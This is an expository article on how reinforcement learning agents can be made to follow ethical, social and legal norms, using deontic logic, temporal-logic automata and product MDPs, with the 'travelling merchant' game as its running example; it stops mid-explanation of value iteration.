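# How reinforcement learning agents can be made to satisfy norms

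## Norms, rewards and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer defines the reward as a number, positive for progress on the task and negative for missteps. The agent acts, observes the result and the reward, and over thousands of attempts moves toward the behaviour with the highest total reward. Reinforcement learning agents have beaten the world champion at the board game Go, and engineers apply the technique to robots, traffic lights and self-driving cars. The agent takes account of law, manners or morals only so far as the designer has included them in the reward, so the behaviour that brings the most reward can break rules that people expect one another to keep.

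A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, must not do or may do. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives an ethical example (help an injured person), a social one (stay in the right lane when not passing) and a legal one (stop at a red light). Norms describe ideal rather than actual behaviour, so the red-light norm still holds when a driver violates it. Norms also cover more than safety. A self-driving car might avoid every collision and still drive so rudely or oddly that human drivers react in dangerous ways, as Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld point out in a plain-language account of their work, Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025).

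Some methods infer norms from human behaviour, for instance by finding a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. It is hard to collect enough demonstrations and to ensure that they show lawful or ethical conduct, and an agent that imitates people may pick up their habits instead of their ideals. The methods below start from explicitly stated norms, which an outsider can read, check and dispute.

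### The Travelling Merchant

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) built a small computer game for testing such methods. Later papers from the same university, TU Wien in Vienna, have kept using it. A merchant crosses a grid from its home to a market on the far side. Some cells hold trees, which yield wood, and others hold rocks, which yield ore. The merchant earns reward for each resource it gathers and each item it unloads at the market, and loses reward for unloading anywhere else.

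Bandits attack in the dangerous cells. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means unloading its goods. It can also try to escape, but this always fails in the published experiments. Later versions of the game add a sunset so that a norm can have a deadline.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, trained the merchant without norms for 3,000 episodes (complete games), by which time the learning curve had been flat for a while. The merchant took the route with the most resources and fought in the dangerous areas. Its rewards gave it no reason to spare a tree, avoid a fight or reach the market by dark.

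### States, actions, rewards and labels

The standard mathematical description of such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The methods in this field use a version with labels, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states. A state of the merchant game fixes the merchant's cell, its inventory and whether bandits are attacking.
- A, the actions available in each state, such as moving north, extracting or fighting.
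- P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- L, a labelling function, which lists the facts true in a state, such as "at tree", "attack", "has ore" or "sundown".

The first four parts suffice for ordinary reinforcement learning. Norms also need the labels, because a rule about trees or sunset must refer to something in the environment. Labelling only states is not enough, because a state labelled "driving" does not by itself violate a ban on drinking at the wheel. The violation depends on what the driver does in that state. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), where MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, therefore attaches labels to pairs of a state and an action.

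In a game, the programmer can easily supply correct labels. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that, for many real problems, it is a strong assumption that such labels are available. They suggest that a separate component, such as object detection from images, could provide them, so that recognising a red light is handled separately from stopping at it. If the detector misses the light, the agent will run it, however well it has learned the norm.

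A policy π is a rule that selects an action in every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect, counting later rewards for less:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state s, π selects each action, E is the average over chance outcomes, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35 now.

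A small map from the 2024 paper shows how such sums lead to violations. The map has one dangerous cell, one rock and one tree on the way to the market. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and unloading an item at the market earns 100. If a norm forbids extracting wood, a merchant that starts from the dangerous cell and obeys the norm gathers ore after two steps and sells it after ten. Its value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, or about 75.4 at γ = 0.9. A merchant that also fells the tree two steps after gathering the ore has the value 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰, or about 143.0, which is roughly 68 points more. A learner that maximises V will fell the tree unless something else is added to the sum.

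### One step of Q-learning

Most of the methods for norms use the Q-function, which is closely related to V. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy does not need to plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning, the most common way of finding these values by trial and error, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step the agent knows four things: the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received and the state s′ in which it arrived. It uses them to correct a single entry:

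target = r + γ × (highest entry for s′)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the merchant stands at a tree and the table holds 40 for extracting there. The merchant extracts and receives 50 points. The highest entry for the next state is 60. With γ = 0.9, the target is 50 + 0.9 × 60 = 104, which exceeds the old entry by 64. With α = 0.1, the agent adds a tenth of that difference, and the entry rises from 40 to 46.4. If the same thing happens again, the difference is 57.6 and the entry rises to 52.16.

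Value spreads backward through the table from the places where the agent receives reward. Suppose every entry starts at zero and the game ends when the merchant sells its goods. The first sale of a single item raises the entry for unloading at the market from 0 to 10. The move that brought the merchant into the market gains nothing in that game, because the entries for the market were still zero when the agent updated it. In the next game that takes the same path, the target for that move is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and its entry rises to 0.9. Value thus moves back about one cell per game, which partly explains why a small map takes thousands of episodes.

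The agent must also try actions that look poor, or it would never discover which ones are better than they look. Under the common epsilon-greedy strategy, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest entry. An agent that learns norms from punishments learns the punishment for a violation by committing it, so its training contains violations.

### Planning with a model, learning without one

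If the probabilities P are known, the agent need not try anything. The values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each value to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × [ R(s, a) + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. A planner starts with arbitrary values, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, and repeats until the values stop changing. Such methods are called model-based because they need a model of the environment, here the transition probabilities.

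The bracket in the Bellman equation has the same form as the target in Q-learning, but the factor in front of it differs. A planner uses P(s, a, s′) to average over all possible outcomes, while a Q-learner takes the step once and uses the outcome that occurred.

In a modified version of the merchant game, an attempt to escape succeeds one time in four. Success leads to a state whose best Q-value is 80 and failure to one whose best Q-value is 20, with no immediate reward in either case. The planner finds the value of an attempt in a single calculation, 0.9 × (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20) = 31.5. The learner has to estimate this value from repeated attempts, without the success probability. Its target is 0.9 × 80 = 72 when an escape succeeds and 0.9 × 20 = 18 when it fails, and each attempt moves the table entry a little toward the target. Since failures are three times as common, the entry drifts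 toward 31.5 and then hovers around it. Such learning is called model-free because the learner does not use the transition probabilities, even though the merchant's simulator contains them.

A planner with a correct model can predict a violation that it has never committed. A model-free learner needs many trials, but it can work in environments where nobody has specified the probabilities. For this reason, Neufeld's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, concentrates on environments unknown to the agent, as does much of the later work.

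### Kinds of norm

An obligation requires something, for example that a passer-by help an injured person. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so "it is forbidden to exceed 50 km/h in town" and "it is obligatory not to exceed 50 km/h in town" express the same norm. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligations, writes Oα for "α is obligatory" and Fα for "α is forbidden".

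Many norms are conditional. The notation O(α | β) means that α is obligatory when β is true, as in the rule that the door ought to be locked at night. A state violates this norm if β is true and α is false. An unlocked door at noon does not violate the rule, because the rule applies only at night.

Permission has two senses. In the weak sense, an act is permitted if no norm forbids it. The methods described here mostly need the strong sense, in which somebody explicitly states a permission that makes an exception to another norm. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs can permit guide dogs. Nobody can violate a permission by not using it, so a blind customer who leaves the guide dog at home breaks no norm.

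A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when another norm has been violated. In an example from Robohub, a driver ought to keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind comes closer than that, the driver ought to slow down and open a larger gap in front. Neufeld distinguishes two readings of such pairs. On the compensatory reading, following the fallback rule makes up for the original violation, so an agent may break the main rule as often as it likes, provided it follows the fallback each time. On the sub-ideal reading, the agent should keep the main rule whenever it can, and the fallback only limits the damage when it cannot. The merchant's "pacifist" norms also pair a main rule with a fallback: the merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it should negotiate by unloading its goods. Neufeld mostly tests the sub-ideal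 reading, which is the stricter of the two.

Obligations also differ in how they stretch over time:

- A punctual obligation applies at each moment at which its condition is true. A cyclist ought to wear a helmet whenever riding.
- A maintenance obligation begins with a trigger and demands that something stay true until a deadline. Once the seat-belt sign lights up, passengers ought to keep their belts fastened until it goes out.
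- An achievement obligation also begins with a trigger, but it asks only that something happen at least once before the deadline. Someone who has promised to do the shopping ought to do it before the shops close.

The dissertation calls the helmet rule a maintenance obligation, but the papers from 2024 onward call it punctual and use "maintenance" only for rules with a deadline.

All these norms regulate conduct. A normative system (a set of norms that apply together) may also contain constitutive norms, which define one thing as counting as another. A ban on speeding applies to particular speeds only because of constitutive norms such as "driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding", which forbid nothing by themselves.

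### Always, eventually, until

An obligation with a deadline concerns a stretch of time, and a reward function R(s, a) sees only one state and one action. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, supplies a language for the stretch. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, and its formulas are true or false of whole sequences of states:

- "Next φ" is true if φ is true one step later.
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ becomes true at some point and φ holds at every step before that.
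- "Eventually φ" is true if φ holds now or at some later step.
- "Always φ" is true if φ holds now and at every later step.

"Eventually" and "always" can be defined using "until". "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never occurs. The original logic deals with infinite sequences, but games and errands end, so LTLf, the version for finite sequences, suits them better.

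For example, a merchant might start at home, pass a tree, enter a dangerous cell and arrive at the market. "Eventually at market" is true of this sequence, but "always not at danger" is false because of the third step. Since the merchant enters the dangerous cell before reaching the market, "not at market until at danger" is true and "not at danger until at market" is false.

Consider now the merchant's duty, having been at home, to visit the market before sundown. It is an achievement obligation, and a sequence complies with it exactly when this formula is true of it:

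always ( if at home, then not ( not at market until sundown ) )

The inner part, "not at market until sundown", describes failure, in which the sun sets before the merchant has visited the market. The formula rules this out from every moment when the merchant is at home. It picks out the compliant sequences but doesn't express an obligation, which no formula of temporal logic can do. A designer can just as well write down the failure and look for sequences that contain it.

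### From a formula to an automaton

For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that accepts exactly the sequences that make the formula true. The automaton processes the labels of one step at a time, and its current state and the new labels determine its next state. It accepts a sequence if the sequence leaves it in a state marked as final. Using the automaton avoids checking the formula against the whole history after every step, which would be slow.

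Three states are enough for the market rule: idle, pending and broken. The automaton starts in idle and moves to pending when the merchant is at home in daylight. From pending, a daylight visit to the market returns it to idle, while sunset moves it to broken, where it stays. Any other step in daylight leaves the state unchanged. If a visit to the market has returned the automaton to idle before sunset, it stays in idle at sunset. If the merchant were first at home after dark, the automaton would go straight to broken. For the compliance formula above, the final states are idle and pending. For a formula that describes the violation, the automaton is the same except that broken is the only final state.

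The automaton remembers the one fact about the past that matters to the norm. Picture a merchant in the forest at the moment when the sun goes down. Its position and inventory do not reveal whether it has already been to the market, so a reward that depends on them alone cannot tell a punctual merchant from a late one. The remedy is to record the automaton's state next to the environment's. The result is a product MDP, whose states are pairs (q, s), with q from the automaton and s from the original MDP. In the notation used above, with δ for the automaton's transition rule:

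P′((q, s), a, (q′, s′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a)), and 0 otherwise

R′((q, s), a) = R(s, a), plus an extra amount if δ(q, L(s, a)) is a final state

The environment keeps its old transition probabilities, and the automaton updates its state after each step. With "broken" as the final state and a negative extra reward, the merchant is now penalized if the sun sets in the state (pending, forest), but not in (idle, forest). The Q-table has separate entries for these two states, so the agent can learn to hurry only in the first.

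The reward in the product depends only on the current pair, so ordinary Q-learning can be used. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi showed in 2018 that a policy that is optimal in the product is also optimal for the original problem with its history-dependent rewards. Neufeld and colleagues extended this result to a product in which the automaton also takes the agent's actions into account.

The construction does not require a model of the environment. The formula determines δ, which the programmer can store as a small table, and a model-free learner discovers the rest by acting. The labels also need not come from the agent's own senses. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) let an outside authority state its formulas over a second set of features, separate from those the agent uses to learn its task. They showed that, under general conditions, the agent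 can still learn to conform as far as possible.

The drawback is that, in the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Neufeld and colleagues argue that this seldom matters for norms, because the size depends on the number of temporal operators and how deeply they are nested, and most norms need only a few. However, each additional norm multiplies the number of states. With five norms that each have a three-state automaton, every state of the original environment becomes as many as 243 states. Many of these combinations can never occur, but a Q-table needs a row for each one that can.

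## How a norm differs from a safety constraint

A planner can use a product MDP to compute the policy most likely to satisfy a temporal-logic formula. Safe reinforcement learning uses such methods to keep agents from doing damage. The formula is typically a safety property, "always φ", which rules out some bad event, such as a collision. Some methods search for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, while others use a shield, which blocks risky actions. Many of these methods have proofs about that probability, and the designer doesn't have to invent an ethical reward by hand. As Neufeld notes, a ban on hitting pedestrians is both a safety constraint and an ethical norm, so it is natural to try the same methods on norms in general.

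The obvious way is to write one formula per norm and join them all:

Φ = φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ

The planner then looks for the policy that makes Φ true with the highest probability. The argument that this cannot work for norms has three premises:

1. Φ is true or false of a whole run. A run that breaks one norm once makes it false, and so does a run that breaks every norm at every step.
2. The planner compares policies only by the probability of Φ, so it has no preference between two policies with the same probability.
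3. Agents get into situations where Φ is already false or certain to become false, and where some behaviour is still better than other behaviour according to the norms.

If all three hold, the planner ignores differences that are relevant to the norms. The first two follow from the construction. The third depends on what norms are like, and both norm conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations support it.

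### Norms that conflict

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot in a building where people walk about. Some messes injure anyone who steps into them, unless the robot has warned the person. One norm requires the robot to prevent injuries, and another forbids talking to people while they are speaking. If someone is about to step into a harmful mess while speaking, the robot can prevent the injury only by interrupting, so it must break one of the norms.

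No policy can now satisfy both norms, so the probability of satisfying Φ is zero under every policy. A robot that gives the warning therefore scores the same as one that interrupts to talk about the weather and lets the person get hurt.

Rare conflicts cause the same problem in long runs. If an unavoidable conflict has a 1% chance of arising each day, independently of other days, the chance of a year without one is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. Over an endless run, that chance is zero, so all policies tie again.

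Classical deontic logic has a related problem, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call normative explosion. Suppose α and β are both obligatory but cannot both be true. Standard principles let us combine them into a single obligation, O(α and β). An impossible statement implies every other statement, and whatever an obligatory statement implies is also obligatory, so everything is obligatory. Logicians can block this derivation, but only by giving up or weakening principles they had considered self-evident.

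Solving both problems requires knowing which norm matters more, and Φ does not contain that information. Kasenberg and Scheutz supply it by letting the agent suspend a norm for a time step in exchange for a penalty.

### Norms that apply after a violation

As formulas, the merchant's two pacifist norms are:

φ₁ = always not at danger

φ₂ = always ( if at danger, then unload )

Three runs show what happens when one joins them:

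| What the merchant does | φ₁ | φ₂ | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of danger | true | true | true |
| Enters danger and unloads | false | true | false |
| Enters danger and fights | false | false | false |

Once the merchant enters a dangerous cell, φ₁ is false for the run, and no later action can make it true. Φ is then false whether the merchant unloads or fights.

This failure can also occur when the probability of satisfying Φ is above zero. Suppose that every route to the market passes a dangerous cell, and that the wind pushes the merchant into it one time in ten. The merchant then satisfies Φ with probability 0.9 whether it would unload or fight in that cell. Since fighting saves the goods, the task reward breaks the tie in favour of fighting.

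Neufeld and colleagues proved a general version of this point in 2022. If a contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force exactly when the main norm is violated, removing it from the set of norms yields an equivalent formula for full compliance. In the table, for example, φ₁ and Φ have the same values in every row. Φ was also a poor guide for the merchant before any violation. On the researchers' map, the merchant has to cross a dangerous area to get anywhere, so the only way to satisfy Φ was to stay near home.

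One could relax the formula to require only weak compliance, which corresponds to the compensatory reading of such norms. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this has the opposite defect, because the main norm can then be deleted without changing the formula unless some other norm depends on it. For the merchant, only φ₂ remains, and the most profitable path that satisfies it leads through both dangerous areas of the map. The researchers' normative supervisor, which checks each action with a logic reasoner, produced the intended behaviour. The merchant entered only the dangerous area it could not avoid and unloaded there. The two proofs do not depend on this comparison, which is somewhat informal because the shielding software was unfinished and the researchers picked the best formula-compliant paths by hand.

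Weak compliance can be the right standard for some cases of legal compensation. In the "gentle murder" example from deontic logic, however, one ought not to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to do so gently. Weak compliance is plainly wrong there, because deleting the norm against killing would permit gentle murders.

A formula Φ only separates the runs that satisfy it from those that don't. The merchant's norms require at least three classes, ranked from best to worst: no violation, a violation with the fallback followed, and a violation with the fallback not followed. No choice of Φ can express that ranking by itself.

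The difficulty predates reinforcement learning. In a puzzle Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, Jones ought to go to help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. Jones does not go. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) recounts how standard deontic logic then yields both an obligation to tell them and an obligation not to. The paper avoids this contradiction by treating norms as constraints that other constraints can pre-empt.

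### Permissions and the privacy act

Permissions raise a different question, which is whether one can write a correct Φ at all. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tested this with a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence against the charge of collecting it.
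- Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

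He then translated the act into temporal logic. "Forbidden to collect" became "always not collect". In deontic logic, permission is usually the absence of a prohibition, so "permitted to collect" became "not always not collect", which is equivalent to "eventually collect". He also added an operator for compensation. The company's conduct satisfies all the resulting formulas and so counts as legal. The translation of the third section is at fault. It reads "if personal information is never collected, then medical information is never collected". The company did collect personal information, so the condition is false and the ban on medical information lapses, just as it would if collecting personal information had been permitted.

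Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example discredits only this translation, since "it may happen" and "it will happen" mean different things. They described the runs instead. A run violates the act if this formula is true of it:

eventually ( no court order, and ( medical collection, or personal collection with no destruction afterwards ) )

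The company's run satisfies this formula because of the medical collection. Alechina and colleagues wrote two more formulas. One covers runs with no offence. The other covers runs that have no illegal medical collection and in which destruction makes up for every illegal collection of personal information. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas.

Governatori had conceded that his example refutes one formalisation, not temporal logic in general. He had also foreseen this kind of reply and considered it useless, because people must first work out which runs are legal, and a logic of norms ought to do that reasoning for them.

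Neufeld and colleagues agreed partly with each. They proved that no formula of temporal logic can both stand for "p is obligatory when q" and be true of exactly the compliant runs. If such a formula existed, it would be true of any run that complies with the obligation. Its negation would stand for "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the same run would comply with that too, and the negation would also have to be true of it, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that truth and compliance match for both the norm and its negation. Someone who uses formulas only to separate compliant runs from the rest can reject that assumption, as Neufeld and colleagues do in the rest of their paper. For a single obligation, their compliance specification is "always, if q then p", which describes the compliant runs.

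### Writing exceptions into the formula

A compliance specification has no room for one norm to defeat another, so the designer must build every exception into the rule it limits. If p is obligatory but a permission allows the opposite when q is true, the designer writes "p is obligatory when q is false". Neufeld gives a traffic example. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. The formula becomes:

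always ( if red light, and not ( turning right and safe ), then not proceeding )

"Safe" must also be defined, for example by counting any move within a metre of another object as unsafe. Each further exception requires rewriting the formula.

The 2022 paper automates this work. The designer states the norms in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. For every combination of labels, a program uses a reasoner to find which obligations hold and marks the combination as bad if any is unfulfilled. The final formula excludes the bad combinations. This partly answers Governatori, since people no longer have to do the legal reasoning, although it still depends on a deontic logic. The number of combinations doubles with each label, so twenty labels give about a million, but the program has to run only once, before training.

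The program handled permissions well. In one test, the norm did not permit the merchant to pick up wood if it already carried some. The best path under the formula matched the supervisor's, and the merchant brought one piece of wood to market. It kept cutting down trees and leaving the wood behind, because cutting alone earned a reward and the norm covered only picking up. When the researchers extended the norm to cutting, with one permission implying another as in the privacy act, the merchant cut down only one tree.

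The formulas in this paper refer only to labels of states, so they can't describe actions directly. "Felling a tree" became "at a tree now, at wood in the next step". A merchant that walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies fits the same description, so the formula would forbid that step too. Labels on state-action pairs, which the later papers use, avoid this confusion.

A single formula Φ can therefore express exceptions and priorities, though writing it is laborious. But it cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations, or conflicts that no priority settles in advance, because no Φ can rank some violations as worse than others.

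### Violation, defeat and the best courses of action

Different accounts of what an obligation is lead to different remedies. In 1958 the American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation by what follows from disobedience. He introduced a statement V, which one can read as "a violation has occurred" or "a sanction is due", and defined:

Oα = necessarily, if α is false, then V is true

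He added the assumption that V is avoidable. The definition turns a question about duty into one about facts, which suits an automaton with a "broken" state. With only one V, however, contrary-to-duty obligations fail again. If being in danger necessarily makes V true, then V is true in danger whether or not the agent unloads, so the definition yields both "if in danger, unload" and "if in danger, do not unload". The definition also cannot represent conflicting obligations, because if α and its opposite are both obligatory, V is unavoidable, which contradicts the added assumption.

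The natural fix is to give each norm its own V. A merchant in danger has then violated the first norm whatever it does next, but it can still avoid violating the second. Temporal logic can describe each violation. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues built a method based on penalizing violations, and it handles contrary-to-duty obligations.

Defeasible rules handle exceptions best. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (Parent, 2026) discusses an example by the philosopher John Horty. One ought not to eat with one's fingers and ought to put one's napkin on one's lap, but if served asparagus, one ought to eat it with one's fingers. The asparagus rule defeats the rule against eating with one's fingers but not the napkin rule.

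A fallback rule can look like an exception because both apply in special cases. Under Parent's test, a special rule overrides a general one only if it is still possible to obey the general rule when the special rule's condition is true. A diner who has been served asparagus could still use a fork, so the asparagus rule is an exception and eating with the fingers is not a violation. A merchant in danger cannot also be out of danger, so the rule about unloading is a fallback and the merchant is still violating the general rule. An agent that mistook this fallback for an exception would treat every dangerous area as permitted once it had unloaded.

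On a third account, an obligation is what the best available courses of action have in common. "If A, then B is obligatory" means that B is true in all the best situations in which A is true. This works well for contrary-to-duty obligations. The best situations contain no danger, but in the best of the situations that do, the merchant unloads.

Exceptions are the difficulty here. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations, but everybody does in the best of the situations that include asparagus, then the best situations include no asparagus. It follows that one ought not to be served asparagus, which is absurd. Parent solves this by ranking situations twice, by how good they are and by how normal they are, and by not counting a general norm as violated when the agent obeys a more specific norm that overrides it.

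### Deontically constrained policy improvement

The third account fits reinforcement learning closely, because an optimal policy is already a best course of action. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds under its optimal actions, those with the highest expected value. The value behind the obligation is distinct from the task reward. A care robot may earn reward for finishing its chores quickly, while decency and custom limit how it does them. Makarova and Abbas never write down the second value function. They work directly with the content of the obligation, as a formula with a probability attached:

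with probability at least λ: Φ until Ψ

Here Φ and Ψ describe states, for example "no hazard" and "at the goal". The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the formula from the starting state. The algorithm improves a policy step by step:

1. Begin with a policy that satisfies the formula, which one can find by computing the highest achievable probability of "Φ until Ψ".
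2. Compute the value V of the current policy and, for each state s, the probability x(s) that a run from s satisfies "Φ until Ψ".
3. At a state s, compute for each action the probability after taking it once, Y(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × x(s′).
4. Discard the actions for which Y(s, a) is below λ. States from which success is impossible keep all their actions.
5. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest Q-value, and adopt it if it improves on the current policy.
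6. Move to the next state, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting policy satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted change at a single state would raise the expected reward. A much better policy may still exist. On a problem with four states, the algorithm raised the value from 69.98 to 71.05, which an exhaustive search confirmed as the best possible. On a robot grid with six states, it stopped at 26.03, although the best policy was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices in step 5 help the algorithm escape such local optima. With a harder formula on the same grid, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at the most favourable setting.

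The proof that the formula stays satisfied also has a gap, at least as the steps are written. Step 3 assumes that the agent takes the new action once and then returns to the old policy, but the agent will take it at every visit. Suppose a merchant must eventually reach the market, and its current policy goes there straight from home. It could also go to the forest, where the only road leads back home. Under the current policy, a merchant in the forest is certain to reach the market, so the detour passes the test in step 4. If gathering wood earns enough reward, the algorithm adopts the detour, and the merchant walks between home and forest forever. In the next pass, going to market would lower the reward, so step 5 rejects it.

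A single threshold also does not solve the contrary-to-duty problem. If the merchant must stay out of danger with probability 0.9, the formula does not limit what it does in the other tenth of runs. The logic would allow a second formula with its own threshold, such as one requiring that, with probability 0.99, the merchant unloads whenever it is in danger. This would distinguish a merchant that unloads from one that fights, but the published experiments use one formula at a time.

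Despite the paper's title, the algorithm is a planner. To compute V, x and Y, it needs the transition probabilities, which Makarova and Abbas assume are known. It also needs a policy that satisfies the formula before it can begin, so it cannot run when norms conflict so badly that no such policy exists. Makarova and Abbas leave norm conflicts to other work.

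## Setting norms aside at a cost in a known environment

If every available policy breaks some norm, a planner needs a measure of how bad each violation is. Kasenberg and Scheutz represent each norm as a pair (w, φ) of a positive weight w and a temporal-logic formula φ. The agent can set a norm aside for one time step by taking a penalty of w, and the planner searches for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. Because each norm keeps its own formula rather than being combined into a single Φ, the total depends on which norms the agent breaks and for how long.

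The vacuum-cleaning robot has four norms:

| Norm | Formula in words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | always, all rooms are clean | 1 |
| N2 | always, the robot is not damaged | 200 |
| N3 | always, no human is injured | 40,000 |
| N4 | always, no talking to a human until that human has stopped speaking | 5 |

The robot's task, cleaning, is one of the norms, and the MDP has no reward function. The planner produces a set of recommended actions for each state. A designer who also wants to maximise a reward can add a second algorithm that chooses among these actions.

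The idea of penalizing skipped steps comes from motion planning. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, considered a self-driving car that should stay in the right lane but finds an obstacle there. They measured how badly a route breaks a rule by erasing parts of it until the rest obeys the rule. Each erased part adds a penalty that depends on its duration and the rule's priority. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, also introduced a measure of partial satisfaction. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that these earlier methods use finite runs and suit deterministic environments. Their own method covers endless runs and actions with uncertain outcomes.

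### Freezing an automaton

An endless run has no last step at which to check whether an automaton is in a final state. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore translate each formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a run based on which states recur. The automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, Fin and Inf. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the states in Fin occur only finitely often and some state in Inf occurs infinitely often. For the norms N1 to N3, this means that the automaton must never enter the state "broken", because it could never leave that state.

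At every time step, the agent chooses for each norm whether to keep it or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the automaton processes the new labels as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state q, as though the step had not happened, and the agent pays the weight:

keep: next state = δ(q, labels), cost 0

suspend: next state = q, cost w

Kasenberg and Scheutz call the result a conflict resolution automaton. For N1, it has two states, "fine" and "broken". If there is a mess on the floor and the robot does not suspend N1, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there. Suspending N1 incurs a cost of 1 and leaves the automaton in "fine", so the norm still applies once the floor is clean. If the mess stays for three steps, the robot must suspend N1 three times.

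The violation cost of a run adds up these payments, with later ones discounted:

Viol = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), a companion paper, defines the same quantity without automata. For each norm, it uses the smallest discounted number of time steps that must be deleted from the run for the remaining steps to satisfy the norm's formula. The violation cost is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its norm's weight.

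This measure can rank the merchant's behaviour in the dangerous cell, which a joint formula could not. Let w₁ be the weight of the norm against being in danger and w₂ the weight of the norm that requires unloading there. Without discounting, the measure is 0 for a merchant that stays out of danger, w₁ for one that spends a single step in danger and unloads, and w₁ + w₂ for one that fights instead. Neufeld and colleagues note that Kasenberg and Scheutz mention neither contrary-to-duty obligations nor permissions, but suspending norms still handles this simple contrary-to-duty case. It is less reliable when obeying the secondary norm takes time. If unloading kept the merchant in danger for three steps and fighting for only one, the totals would be 3w₁ for unloading and w₁ + w₂ for fighting, so the planner would recommend fighting whenever w₂ is less than 2w₁. The method adds nothing for permissions,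 so the designer still has to write each exception into the formula it limits.

### From the product MDP to a policy

The planner works on a product MDP with one automaton for each norm. Each action in this MDP combines an ordinary action with a decision to keep or suspend each norm, so with four norms, every ordinary action has 2⁴ = 16 versions. An artificial step before the first one lets the agent suspend norms in the initial state too.

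The planner then looks for end components, which are regions where the agent could remain forever. An end component consists of a set of states and a selection of actions for each state. By using only those actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other, and no random outcome can take it outside the set. An end component is accepting if, for every automaton, at least one of its pairs of Fin and Inf meets the condition that the component contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. For the vacuum robot, an accepting end component might include both rooms and the docking station, with no automaton in "broken".

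Kasenberg and Scheutz took this step from *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011). In that paper, a robot must satisfy one formula, such as forever collecting a surveillance task, watching for an event in the right place and returning for the next task. Once the robot is inside an accepting end component, it can satisfy the formula with certainty by repeatedly using all of the component's actions. The highest probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the highest probability of reaching such a component, which Ding and colleagues compute with a linear program. When norms conflict, the ordinary product may have no accepting end component. Allowing the agent to suspend norms creates such components, because the agent can keep a norm's automaton out of the "broken" state by accepting a penalty.

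Reaching an accepting region is then not enough, since some regions require many more suspensions than others. Kasenberg and Scheutz compare them by value iteration, the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation, with costs in place of rewards:

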